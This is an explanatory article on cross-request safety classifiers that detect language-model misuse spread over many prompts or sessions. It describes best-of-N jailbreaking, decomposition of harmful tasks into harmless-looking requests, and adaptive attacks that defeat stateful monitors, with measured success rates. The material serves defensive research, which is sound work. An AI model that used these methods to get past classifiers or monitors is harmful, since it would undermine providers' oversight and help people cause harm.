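# Cross-request safety classifiers: detecting language-model misuse that shows only across many prompts

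## What a classifier can and cannot learn from one request

A safety classifier is an automated system, usually a small machine-learning model, that screens a deployed language model's traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Providers use classifiers in addition to training the model itself to refuse such requests. Most classifiers evaluate one request or one conversation at a time. A cross-request classifier evaluates requests from several sessions or accounts together to detect misuse that isn't evident from any single request.

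A request is one prompt sent to a model, along with its context and the model's output. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools), and its requests share a context. An account is the identity under which a customer sends requests, and one person may hold several. A single-request classifier uses only the current request and the session that request belongs to.

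A single-request classifier misses three cases of misuse. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone resends a refused prompt with slight changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers one version. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The classifier gives the last version the same score it would have given if the user had never sent the others.

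Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look permissible and combining the answers elsewhere. Contractors at Trajectory Labs did this in 2026 while testing Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.1. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective but allowed the pieces, because each was defensive or educational and within policy. Ten such attempts led to four working exploits, all with the help of a weaker second model.

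An intrusion can also run through many sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets. Software outside the model split the operation into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

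### One request through a deployed system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of single-request screening. They are trained on synthetic examples generated using a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which has two checks. An input classifier scores the prompt, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise the model begins its answer, while an output classifier scores the text as it streams and can cut it off partway. The account that sent the request matters mainly for permissions, since Anthropic gives vetted organisations looser safeguards.

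Using separate classifiers to check the prompt and the answer worked quite well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing and refused a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Their weakness was that each read only half of the exchange. If the user sets up a code in the prompt, a classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful content written in that code.

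*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier", which scores the output using the whole conversation as context. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers. The exchange classifier did better because it reads together two texts that look harmless separately. Cross-request classifiers apply the same idea beyond a single conversation.

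A capable classifier is expensive to run on everything, so the production system works in stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's own internal activations, scores every exchange at almost no cost while the model writes. When that score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes on to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores:

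z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the component's estimated odds that the exchange is harmful. The system refuses when z_final exceeds a second threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

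Google has also deployed misuse probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone decides when its score is clearly low or clearly high, and a language model decides the uncertain cases in between.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes the same two stages for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. A blocked request is no longer always refused, because on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive without Anthropic having to link them to each other.

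### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A classifier's performance is measured by its recall, the share of real misuse it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are likely benign, a "safety margin" that lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and reported at the time that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions.

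A provider can change a classifier's rules as well as its threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the constitution of its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Better rules can thus remove errors that a change in threshold could only trade for other errors, but they cannot supply facts missing from the request.

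The third number is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse. Nobody outside the providers knows it, but it must be small. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. If the base rate were one request in 100,000, a million requests would contain 10 harmful ones. Even a very good classifier, with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, would flag those 10 along with about 500 harmless requests, so only one flag in 51 would be correct.

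High recall on a test set can also mislead. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's cybersecurity coverage test, which measures the share of harmful examples flagged. But such a test starts from examples that someone could recognise as harmful, so unflagged pieces like those of Trajectory Labs, each within policy, would not count as misses.

### Weak evidence that adds up

Joint analysis can add information in two quite different ways, and the simpler one is accumulation. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the arithmetic:

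posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier an observation is if the sender is an attacker than if the sender is harmless. If the prior odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and the account sends a request with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 1.5 to 100,000, or about 1 to 67,000. No provider would act on odds that low, and a threshold low enough to catch such a request would block a large part of ordinary traffic.

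Now let the same account send 40 requests of this sort, each independent of the others. The likelihood ratios multiply:

1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million, and 11 million × 1/100,000 ≈ 110

After 40 requests, the odds are about 110 to 1 that the account belongs to an attacker. They passed 1 to 1 at the 29th request. A single-request classifier would have let all 40 through, because it discards each score before the next request arrives. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds start at −11.5 and rise by about 0.41 with each request. Keeping a running sum of scores is therefore a reasonable design when the assumptions hold.

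Requests from the same sender are seldom fully independent. Independence here means that, once we know whether the sender is an attacker or harmless, one request doesn't help predict the next. But real users work on projects, so their requests are related. A student on a network security course who sends one faintly suspicious request will probably send 39 more, and the later ones add little evidence. If the 40 requests carry only as much independent evidence as 20, the posterior odds that the sender is an attacker drop from 110:1 to about 1:30. If they carry only as much as 10, the odds are about 1:1,700. A system that multiplies the evidence from all 40 requests as if they were independent will therefore wrongly flag the student with high confidence.

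The calculation also assumes that each of the 40 requests is evidence of misuse. Suppose a suspicious feature appears in 30% of attackers' requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 1.5. A request without the feature is then slight evidence that the sender is harmless, with a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A typical attacker's 40 requests would include 12 with the feature and 28 without, which together multiply the odds that the sender is an attacker by only about 3. A detector that counts only the suspicious requests will overestimate those odds, especially for heavy users, who send more requests of every kind.

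Brown and colleagues handle these problems by calibration. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, removes duplicates, and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. When the sum passes a threshold that the researchers set on held-out data, a language model reviews the group. The sum need not be a true probability, because it is used only to select groups for review.

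Combining evidence across requests matters most when an attacker has to try many times. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks (those that work across many different queries) slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. This requires something other than the single-request classifier to detect the failed attempts.

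### Evidence that lies only in the combination

Adding scores is useless when harmless users and attackers are equally likely to send each request. Each likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the total is zero however many requests are added. The requests can still be informative together if attackers combine them differently than harmless users do.

Suppose that in a given week 1 in 100 harmless users sends a request of kind A and 1 in 100 sends one of kind B, independently, so 1 in 10,000 sends both. Suppose 1 in 100 attackers also sends each kind, but the same attackers send both because their task needs both. Seeing only A doesn't change the odds that a user is an attacker, and neither does seeing only B. Seeing both multiplies the odds by 100. If the task needs four such requests, seeing all four multiplies the odds by a million, which turns prior odds of 1 to 100,000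 into 10 to 1, even though each request alone is no evidence of an attack.

Neither a different threshold nor a better classifier can recover this evidence from single requests, because no single request contains it. The detector has to combine related requests and identify the task they jointly serve. This is harder than keeping a sum of scores, which takes only one number per request. To judge the combination, the detector needs the content of the requests, or at least a summary good enough to show how they fit together. It must also find the related requests among an enormous number of unrelated ones, with no suspicion scores to guide the search.

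Even the whole combination may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic, in setting out which cybersecurity uses Fable 5 should block, observes that penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, do many of the same things as criminals. The two differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. In the constructed example, harmless users sent the four pieces together only by coincidence, about once in 100 million. If 1 in 2,000 harmless users is a professional whose job requires all four, the factor falls from a million to about 20, and the posterior odds fall from 10:1 to about 1:5,000. Joining the requests can reveal the task, but whether the sender may perform it often depends on facts outside the traffic, such as a contract or a verified identity.

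Many real cases mix the two forms of evidence. Each piece of an intrusion may be very slightly suspicious on its own, and the pieces may be far more suspicious together. Researchers still build defences for each form. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares methods that accumulate earlier decisions with one that summarises a user's history and judges the summary together with the current request.

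### Long conversations and separate sessions

Spreading a task over many messages does not by itself defeat a single-request classifier. In an ordinary chat, each new request includes the earlier conversation because the model needs that text to reply, so the classifier can read it too. If someone asks for four pieces of a harmful task in one conversation, the last request includes all four.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One cause is that averaging a probe's score over all the text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long harmless one. They improved results on long inputs by basing the score on the highest-scoring parts of the text, but they say that jailbreaks and conversations of many turns remain only partly solved. Better training or a stronger classifier can reduce these engineering problems.

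Each new session begins with an empty context, so the classifier receives the fourth piece of a task without the other three, even when the same account sends it a minute later. Brown and colleagues tested the same monitor, with the same instructions, on difficult cybersecurity exercises split either within one context or across several. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught essentially every attack split within one context and about 20% of those spread across separate contexts.

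Single-request and cross-request classifiers also differ in what they require a provider to store. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing a request. A single-request classifier still works fully under ZDR because everything it reads comes with the request. A classifier that links separate sessions needs the provider to keep something from earlier ones, even if only a score. Anthropic gave attacks "that operate across many requests" as one reason for keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

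## Best-of-N jailbreaking and the trail that repeated attempts leave

Best-of-N jailbreaking means repeatedly sending slight variations of a refused prompt, where N is the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to test safeguards. The method requires no knowledge of a model's inner workings. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since June 2026, gives it as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across several requests.

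Repetition works because a language model picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Changing the prompt slightly adds more variation. Hughes and colleagues found that, over 500 attempts, varying the prompts got answers to 3.5 to 22 times as many harmful prompts as resending the originals, depending on the model. When they sent a successful text prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, so success depends largely on chance.

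Some safeguards also vary between attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied SAGE, a published defence that instructs the model to judge a prompt before answering it. The model generates that judgement with the same randomness as its answer, so each attempt samples a new safety decision. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text. They measured how this affects attacks, but not how much delay, computing or mistaken refusals it adds.

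### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.001, the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts. An attacker still has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, about 63% in 1,000 and more than 99% in 5,000.

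Hughes and colleagues measured how attack success rises with repeated attempts, using 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts for testing safeguards. They sent up to 10,000 variations of each prompt. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of prompts that the model answered at least once, reached 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the same prompts when asked once without any variation, and 41% after 100 varied attempts. Both models date from 2024, and their providers have long since replaced them.

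These figures don't fit a single value of p. An ASR of 41% after 100 attempts would imply p ≈ 0.5%, and the formula would then predict 99.5% after 1,000. The measured rate was still only 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the ASR:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. A curve through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(ASR). Hughes and colleagues used this form to predict the ASR at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 attempts on text prompts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

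Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the same data to explain the slower curve. They found that each prompt does follow 1 − (1 − p)^N, but p differs greatly between prompts, and a few very hard ones hold down the average success rate. For example, if one prompt has p = 0.1 and another has p = 0.0001, then after 100 attempts at each, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded with the first and has a 1% chance with the second, so the average is about 50%. After 10,000 attempts it is about 82%. If both prompts had the mean p, the success rate would already be 99% after 100 attempts.

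More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A provider can't infer the risk of its most dangerous prompts from an average, because those prompts may be much harder or much easier than the rest. Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was similar across most models, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the prompt itself.

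The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found that the exponent drifts as N grows. In Biroli's mathematical model, the share of prompts that have not yet produced a jailbreak falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate the success of an attacker who keeps trying. The earlier forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were also too low for the models with the highest final success rates. However, Biroli tested only small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

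A safeguard's average performance on single attempts can also be a poor guide to how well it withstands repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful prompts on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet at least one attempt succeeded for 12 of the prompts against SAGE and for 10 against the classifier, because the classifier's 440 or so failures were concentrated on fewer prompts than SAGE's 20 or so.

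### Evidence on newer models

The evidence is more scattered for models released since 2024. The conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues (2025), adds that the method works against OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On three open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 11%, 17% and 4% per attempt, and 89%, 92% and 62% over 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, all three rates over 100 attempts would have been at least 98%.

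Anthropic's 2026 models resist single attempts far better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed ways of disguising a prompt, and 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These are not best-of-N results, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. If every prompt had the same chance of success per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts of this kind per prompt would succeed with about 82% of prompts on Opus 4.8 and 33% on Fable 5. Any variation between prompts would lower these shares. The study also found that attacks that adapt to the model's replies did much better on both models.

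An attacker can also aim best-of-N at a classifier alone. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to act as a single-request classifier. They got 60% of 35 harmful prompts past it, with up to 4,800 attempts per prompt, but did not check whether a model would then have answered. Production classifiers that providers train for the task should be harder to pass than Luna, a general-purpose model following instructions.

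### Counting flags on one account

The simplest use of the trail is to count flags and close the account when there are too many. Suppose that the classifier flags half of all attempts, that the provider closes an account at its tenth flag, and that p is again 0.001. The account then lasts about 20 attempts, and the chance that one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

An attacker would need about 35 such accounts for an even chance of success, since 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49. That is about 700 attempts in total, the same as with a single account that stayed open. Closing accounts makes the attacker pay for 35 accounts instead of one, but it doesn't make any attempt less likely to work.

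If f is the share of attempts that the classifier flags and k is the number of flags at which the provider closes the account, then for small p:

accounts for an even chance ≈ 0.69 × f / (k × p)

Closing accounts at the fifth flag would double the number of accounts needed to about 70. If the classifier flagged only 5% of attempts, each account would last about 200 attempts, and four accounts would be enough. If p were 1 in 100,000, the attacker would need about 3,500 accounts. The effects of better single-request classifiers and account closure therefore multiply.

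The calculation assumes that p is the same for every attempt, that the provider closes the account before the next attempt arrives, and that a single answer is enough. If a project needed ten successes, the attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average, or 500 accounts. Each new account must require something, such as a payment card or a phone number, and must start with a clean record. If the provider can link the accounts, the count carries over from one to the next.

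Some attacks take far more than 700 requests. An automated search by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI safeguards, took about 660,000 queries to defeat Constitutional Classifiers and raised many flags. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) say in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that batch-level monitoring may detect these flags.

Simply counting flags penalizes busy customers. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless account collects its tenth flag after about 20,000 requests, which a large business could send in a day. A provider that never reset the count would eventually close every busy account. It could count flags as a share of traffic or only within a short period, but it would still treat ten unrelated mistakes like ten attempts at the same harmful prompt. To tell these apart, it has to check whether the requests resemble one another.

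### Finding near-duplicates

Near-duplicate detection looks for requests that are almost the same. It has four steps:

1. The detector converts each request into a compact form. This can be a fingerprint, a set of short codes computed from pieces of the input, so that nearly identical inputs share most of their codes. It can also be an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places inputs with similar content close together.
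2. It compares the new request with a store of recent ones, from the same account or from all accounts.
3. It counts the requests that are closer than a set distance, or averages the distances to the nearest ones.
4. If the result passes a threshold, the provider acts. It may refuse the request, close the account or send the whole group for review.

Looking for exact copies of a prompt isn't enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking. Zhang and colleagues removed superficial formatting differences before comparing prompts, but none of the best-of-N variants became identical.

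The idea comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers who can't inspect the classifier usually find one by sending it thousands of similar images and observing the labels. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this search instead of trying to recognise the finished image. Their defence is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries.

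Chen and colleagues' detector stored an embedding of each image that an account had sent and computed the average distance from a new image to its 50 nearest neighbours. It flagged the new image if that distance fell below a threshold, which they set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would be flagged. The provider would cancel the account after each detection, so they measured how many accounts an attack would use up, as in the calculation above. One standard attack took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, and another took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is almost the fastest possible rate for a method that needs 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues also noted that storing users' images for longer than necessary is a privacy risk, and embeddings avoided the need to keep full copies.

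Keeping a separate record for each account doesn't work against someone who can easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each image with recent queries from all users. It used fingerprints made with one-way hashes, which are easy to compute from an image but very hard to reverse. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and rejecting every detected query cut the attacks' success rate to 0%, even when the attacker kept going. It clears its stored fingerprints every day or two, which limits storage but gives an attacker a fresh start each time. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) cites the Blacklight team's estimate that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker had to wait for daily resets.

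The designers of both defences tested them against attackers who knew how they worked and disguised their queries, and the defences largely withstood these attacks. Feng and colleagues later tested four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the original detector, against stronger adaptive attacks, and the attacks' success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. This was partly because every visible rejection gives the attacker information about the similarity rule. Chen and colleagues had already suggested closing an account after a random delay, so that the attacker wouldn't know which query had triggered detection.

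Related requests are harder to match in text than in images, because two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. Sabolić and colleagues ran the first test of such a defence against repeated jailbreak attempts on language models. They adapted the monitor of Brown and colleagues, which groups requests by embedding. When a group reached five distinct members, a second language model read a sample and decided whether the group as a whole was an attack. If it was, the system blocked every later request that fell into the group. This reduced the success rate of best-of-N from 60% to 11%, but attacks the researchers designed against this defence still succeeded with up to 100% of the harmful prompts.

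The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, versus 0.35% for the single-request classifier alone. The true rate could be higher, since Sabolić and colleagues had removed borderline prompts from their harmless traffic. They did little tuning and expect that more would help. At a rate close to 3.5%, though, a provider could use the groups to choose what to review but could hardly block them automatically.

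### Harmless repetition

Li and colleagues assumed that harmless users rarely send such similar images. This isn't always true even for images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a detector may flag successive stills from a security camera. Harmless repetition is common with language models, and a detector has to handle several kinds.

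Automatic retries are the easiest harmless repeats to distinguish from an attack. Software that loses its connection often resends the same request, sometimes many times, but the detector that Sabolić and colleagues built doesn't count an exact repeat as a new member of the group. People who reword a harmless question after a mistaken refusal are harder to distinguish from attackers, because their first few requests look like the start of a best-of-N attack. The number of attempts helps separate them, since hardly anyone rewords the same question 700 times. An attacker whose chance of success per attempt is p = 0.001 needs about that many attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

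Evaluation suites can't be separated in this way. Hughes and colleagues sent up to 1.6 million requests per model in their experiment. This was technically an attack, so it would have looked exactly like one in a provider's logs. Companies that test their own products leave similar trails on a smaller scale. As with penetration testers, the provider needs information from outside the traffic, which it can get by registering the test accounts in advance.

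Templated business traffic is probably the largest source of harmless near-duplicates. A company may send 50,000 requests that differ only in a customer's name and complaint, and a detector that measured similarity alone would flag nearly all of them. Combining similarity with the single-request classifier's flags makes this traffic much easier to distinguish from an attack. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag about 25 of the 50,000 requests, compared with about 350 of the 700 in the attack above.

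This works only if the classifier's mistakes are spread roughly at random, which they may not be when requests share most of their wording. If a security company uses a template to ask the model to explain each newly published software flaw, the classifier may flag almost every request, and the group then resembles an attack in both its similarity and its flags. The content can still distinguish the two, because an attacker keeps rewording the same question while the company asks about a different flaw each time. The outputs can also help, since a best-of-N attack produces a long run of refusals and tends to stop soon after the first answer.

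## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

The pieces of a decomposed task need not resemble one another, unlike the variants in a best-of-N attack. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a person building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate chats. The questions have little wording in common, but the person can use all the answers to build the robot.

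### What counts as decomposition

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* gives a precise definition. The provider's model must refuse the task when someone asks for it outright, and the attacker must be unable to complete it without that model. The attacker must also be able to split the task into at least two requests, each of which a single-request classifier should allow if it arrived alone from an account with no history. No single answer completes the task, but the answers together do. If the task needs a set of components I, and the answer to request k supplies the set Aₖ, then:

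I ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ, but I ⊄ Aₖ for any single k

Researchers have to check whether each piece is permissible, because that depends on the provider's policy and classifier. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 253 agent tasks and uses three guard models (classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe) to check every piece without the full task or the neighbouring pieces.

A best-of-N attacker needs only one success in many attempts, but someone who decomposes a task needs an answer to every piece. Blocking one necessary piece is enough to stop them, provided that they can't reword it or find the answer elsewhere. If a classifier independently blocked each of seven pieces with a probability of 10%, and the attacker never retried, all seven would get through only 48% of the time. But decomposition doesn't produce the long run of refusals or the near-duplicate prompts that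 a detector can look for in a best-of-N attack.

A multi-turn jailbreak differs from decomposition because its final answer is itself forbidden. The attacker leads the model step by step, within one conversation, to an answer it would have refused to give at the start, and a single-request classifier can take all the earlier turns as input. Decomposition can also take place in one conversation, but it doesn't have to, because the model can answer each piece without the others in its context.

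### Where the idea came from

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called the idea "mosaic prompts". They argued that a filter can only check whether each text passing through it is permissible, and has no access to the other pieces or the plan for joining them. They credit Isaac Asimov with finding a similar loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

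They also pointed out that the attacker must know how the pieces fit together. In the extreme case, a model will supply any letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already has the forbidden text can ask for its letters in the right order. Decomposition is thus most useful to people who know the plan but lack some of the parts.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, introduced the name "decomposition attacks" and a new measure of success. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces forbidden text. A decomposition can succeed without any such text, so they measured what the attacker learns. A small model answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry before and after it had questioned a larger one, and they compared the probabilities that it gave to the correct answer:

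leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The first factor keeps scores low for trivial gains. With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2.0, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02. With Mistral-7B as the attacker on biology questions, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average and triggered the safety filter 0.34 times per attack. PAIR, an automated jailbreak, leaked 0.43 and triggered it 1.15 times. Any defence that caps this leakage provably makes the model less useful, since harmless users want much of the same information.

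Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) added a second model in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A capable model with safeguards does the hard but harmless part of a task, and a weaker model without them does the easy but malicious part. They tested this on 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. GPT-4 judged the results. All these models are long out of date.

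The arrangement still makes detection harder, because the provider of the capable model never receives the malicious part. Even if that provider linked every request correctly, it could judge only the harmless part of the task. Trajectory Labs' working exploits against Fable 5.1 also relied on a weaker second model.

### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) tests how much an attacker gains from decomposition and how easily a defender can detect it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and revised the paper in April 2026. Some of the same authors also built the monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts.

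In BSD's threat model, the attacker runs a weak, unrestricted model and can query a strong model with safeguards. The weak model splits the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender can track each user across sessions through a stable account.

Existing test questions didn't suit this purpose. Two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the collection from which Glukhov and colleagues had drawn theirs, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones, and kept a question only if it passed three filters:

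- Several strong models that answer harmful questions all chose the same answer, which then served as the correct one.
- A safety-trained Claude Sonnet model refused the question.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the candidate questions survived, leaving 50 on biology. The same process produced another 15 on cybersecurity. The questions are multiple-choice, so they test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. No expert confirmed the answers.

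The benchmark defines uplift as the share of questions an attack gets right minus the share the weak model gets right alone. The table gives these shares for the biology questions, with at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. The last column is for the researchers' improved version of decomposition.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
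| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Decomposition did not consistently beat jailbreaking, since the best jailbreak did as well or better on four of the seven models. Its clearest lead was on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. The weak model scored close to chance, about 25% with four options, so the uplift through GPT-5 was roughly 26 percentage points. The uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

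Splitting a question helps by avoiding refusals, not by improving the answer. On WMDP questions, which the strong model answers without refusing, decomposition did worse than asking directly. Even after splitting, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so many pieces didn't meet the strict definition, but the attack often worked without them. Similarly, in a test by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the pieces but still gave answers that were useful once combined.

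Brown and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell pieces of BSD questions from pieces of WMDP questions. They reported the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model from Meta, reached 0.60 on decompositions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

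They then moved from judging prompts to judging users. A simple monitor that read each user's latest requests worked when about half of those requests were harmful, but failed when most were ordinary, because earlier harmful requests had dropped out of its window. Their stateful monitor kept the 30 requests with the highest single-request scores from the user's whole history and had a language model judge the user from them. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

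A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still miss most attackers at the low false positive rates that a provider needs. If the scores of attackers and harmless users were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless users would catch only about 21% of attackers. However, the harmless users in this test were unusually hard to distinguish from attackers, since their requests came from questions about hazardous subjects.

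The monitor also relies on single-request scores to choose which 30 requests to keep. If a user sends 400 requests, and five of them are pieces of a harmful task that look no more suspicious than the rest, the judge will on average receive fewer than one of the five. The design can therefore add up weak signs of misuse from individual requests, but it will usually miss evidence that appears only when the requests are read together.

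### Two results on monitors that read a growing conversation

A sequential monitor reads the conversation so far after each new message and decides whether to stop it. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful tasks they had split into pieces and checked by hand. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy cite a 93% defence success rate for this monitor on DecomposedHarm. Their own audit of a cumulative monitor on 6,000 conversations found 12% recall and a 15% false positive rate.

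The attacks in DecomposedHarm and the audit were quite different. DecomposedHarm splits its agent tasks into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven. The audit used four-turn conversations, and its prompts came largely from public jailbreak collections that use role-play and invented personas. An attack counted as successful when the model gave a harmful answer. Many of the audit's attacks were multi-turn jailbreaks rather than decompositions by the definition above, although Pratap and colleagues call them decompositions.

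Pratap and colleagues suggest that the individual pieces in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than their own prompts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It turned the DecomposedHarm tasks into full agent runs with simulated tools. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful runs, and one that read the whole history caught 96%. Much of the evidence of misuse was therefore in single messages, though these were the agent's messages, not the user's.

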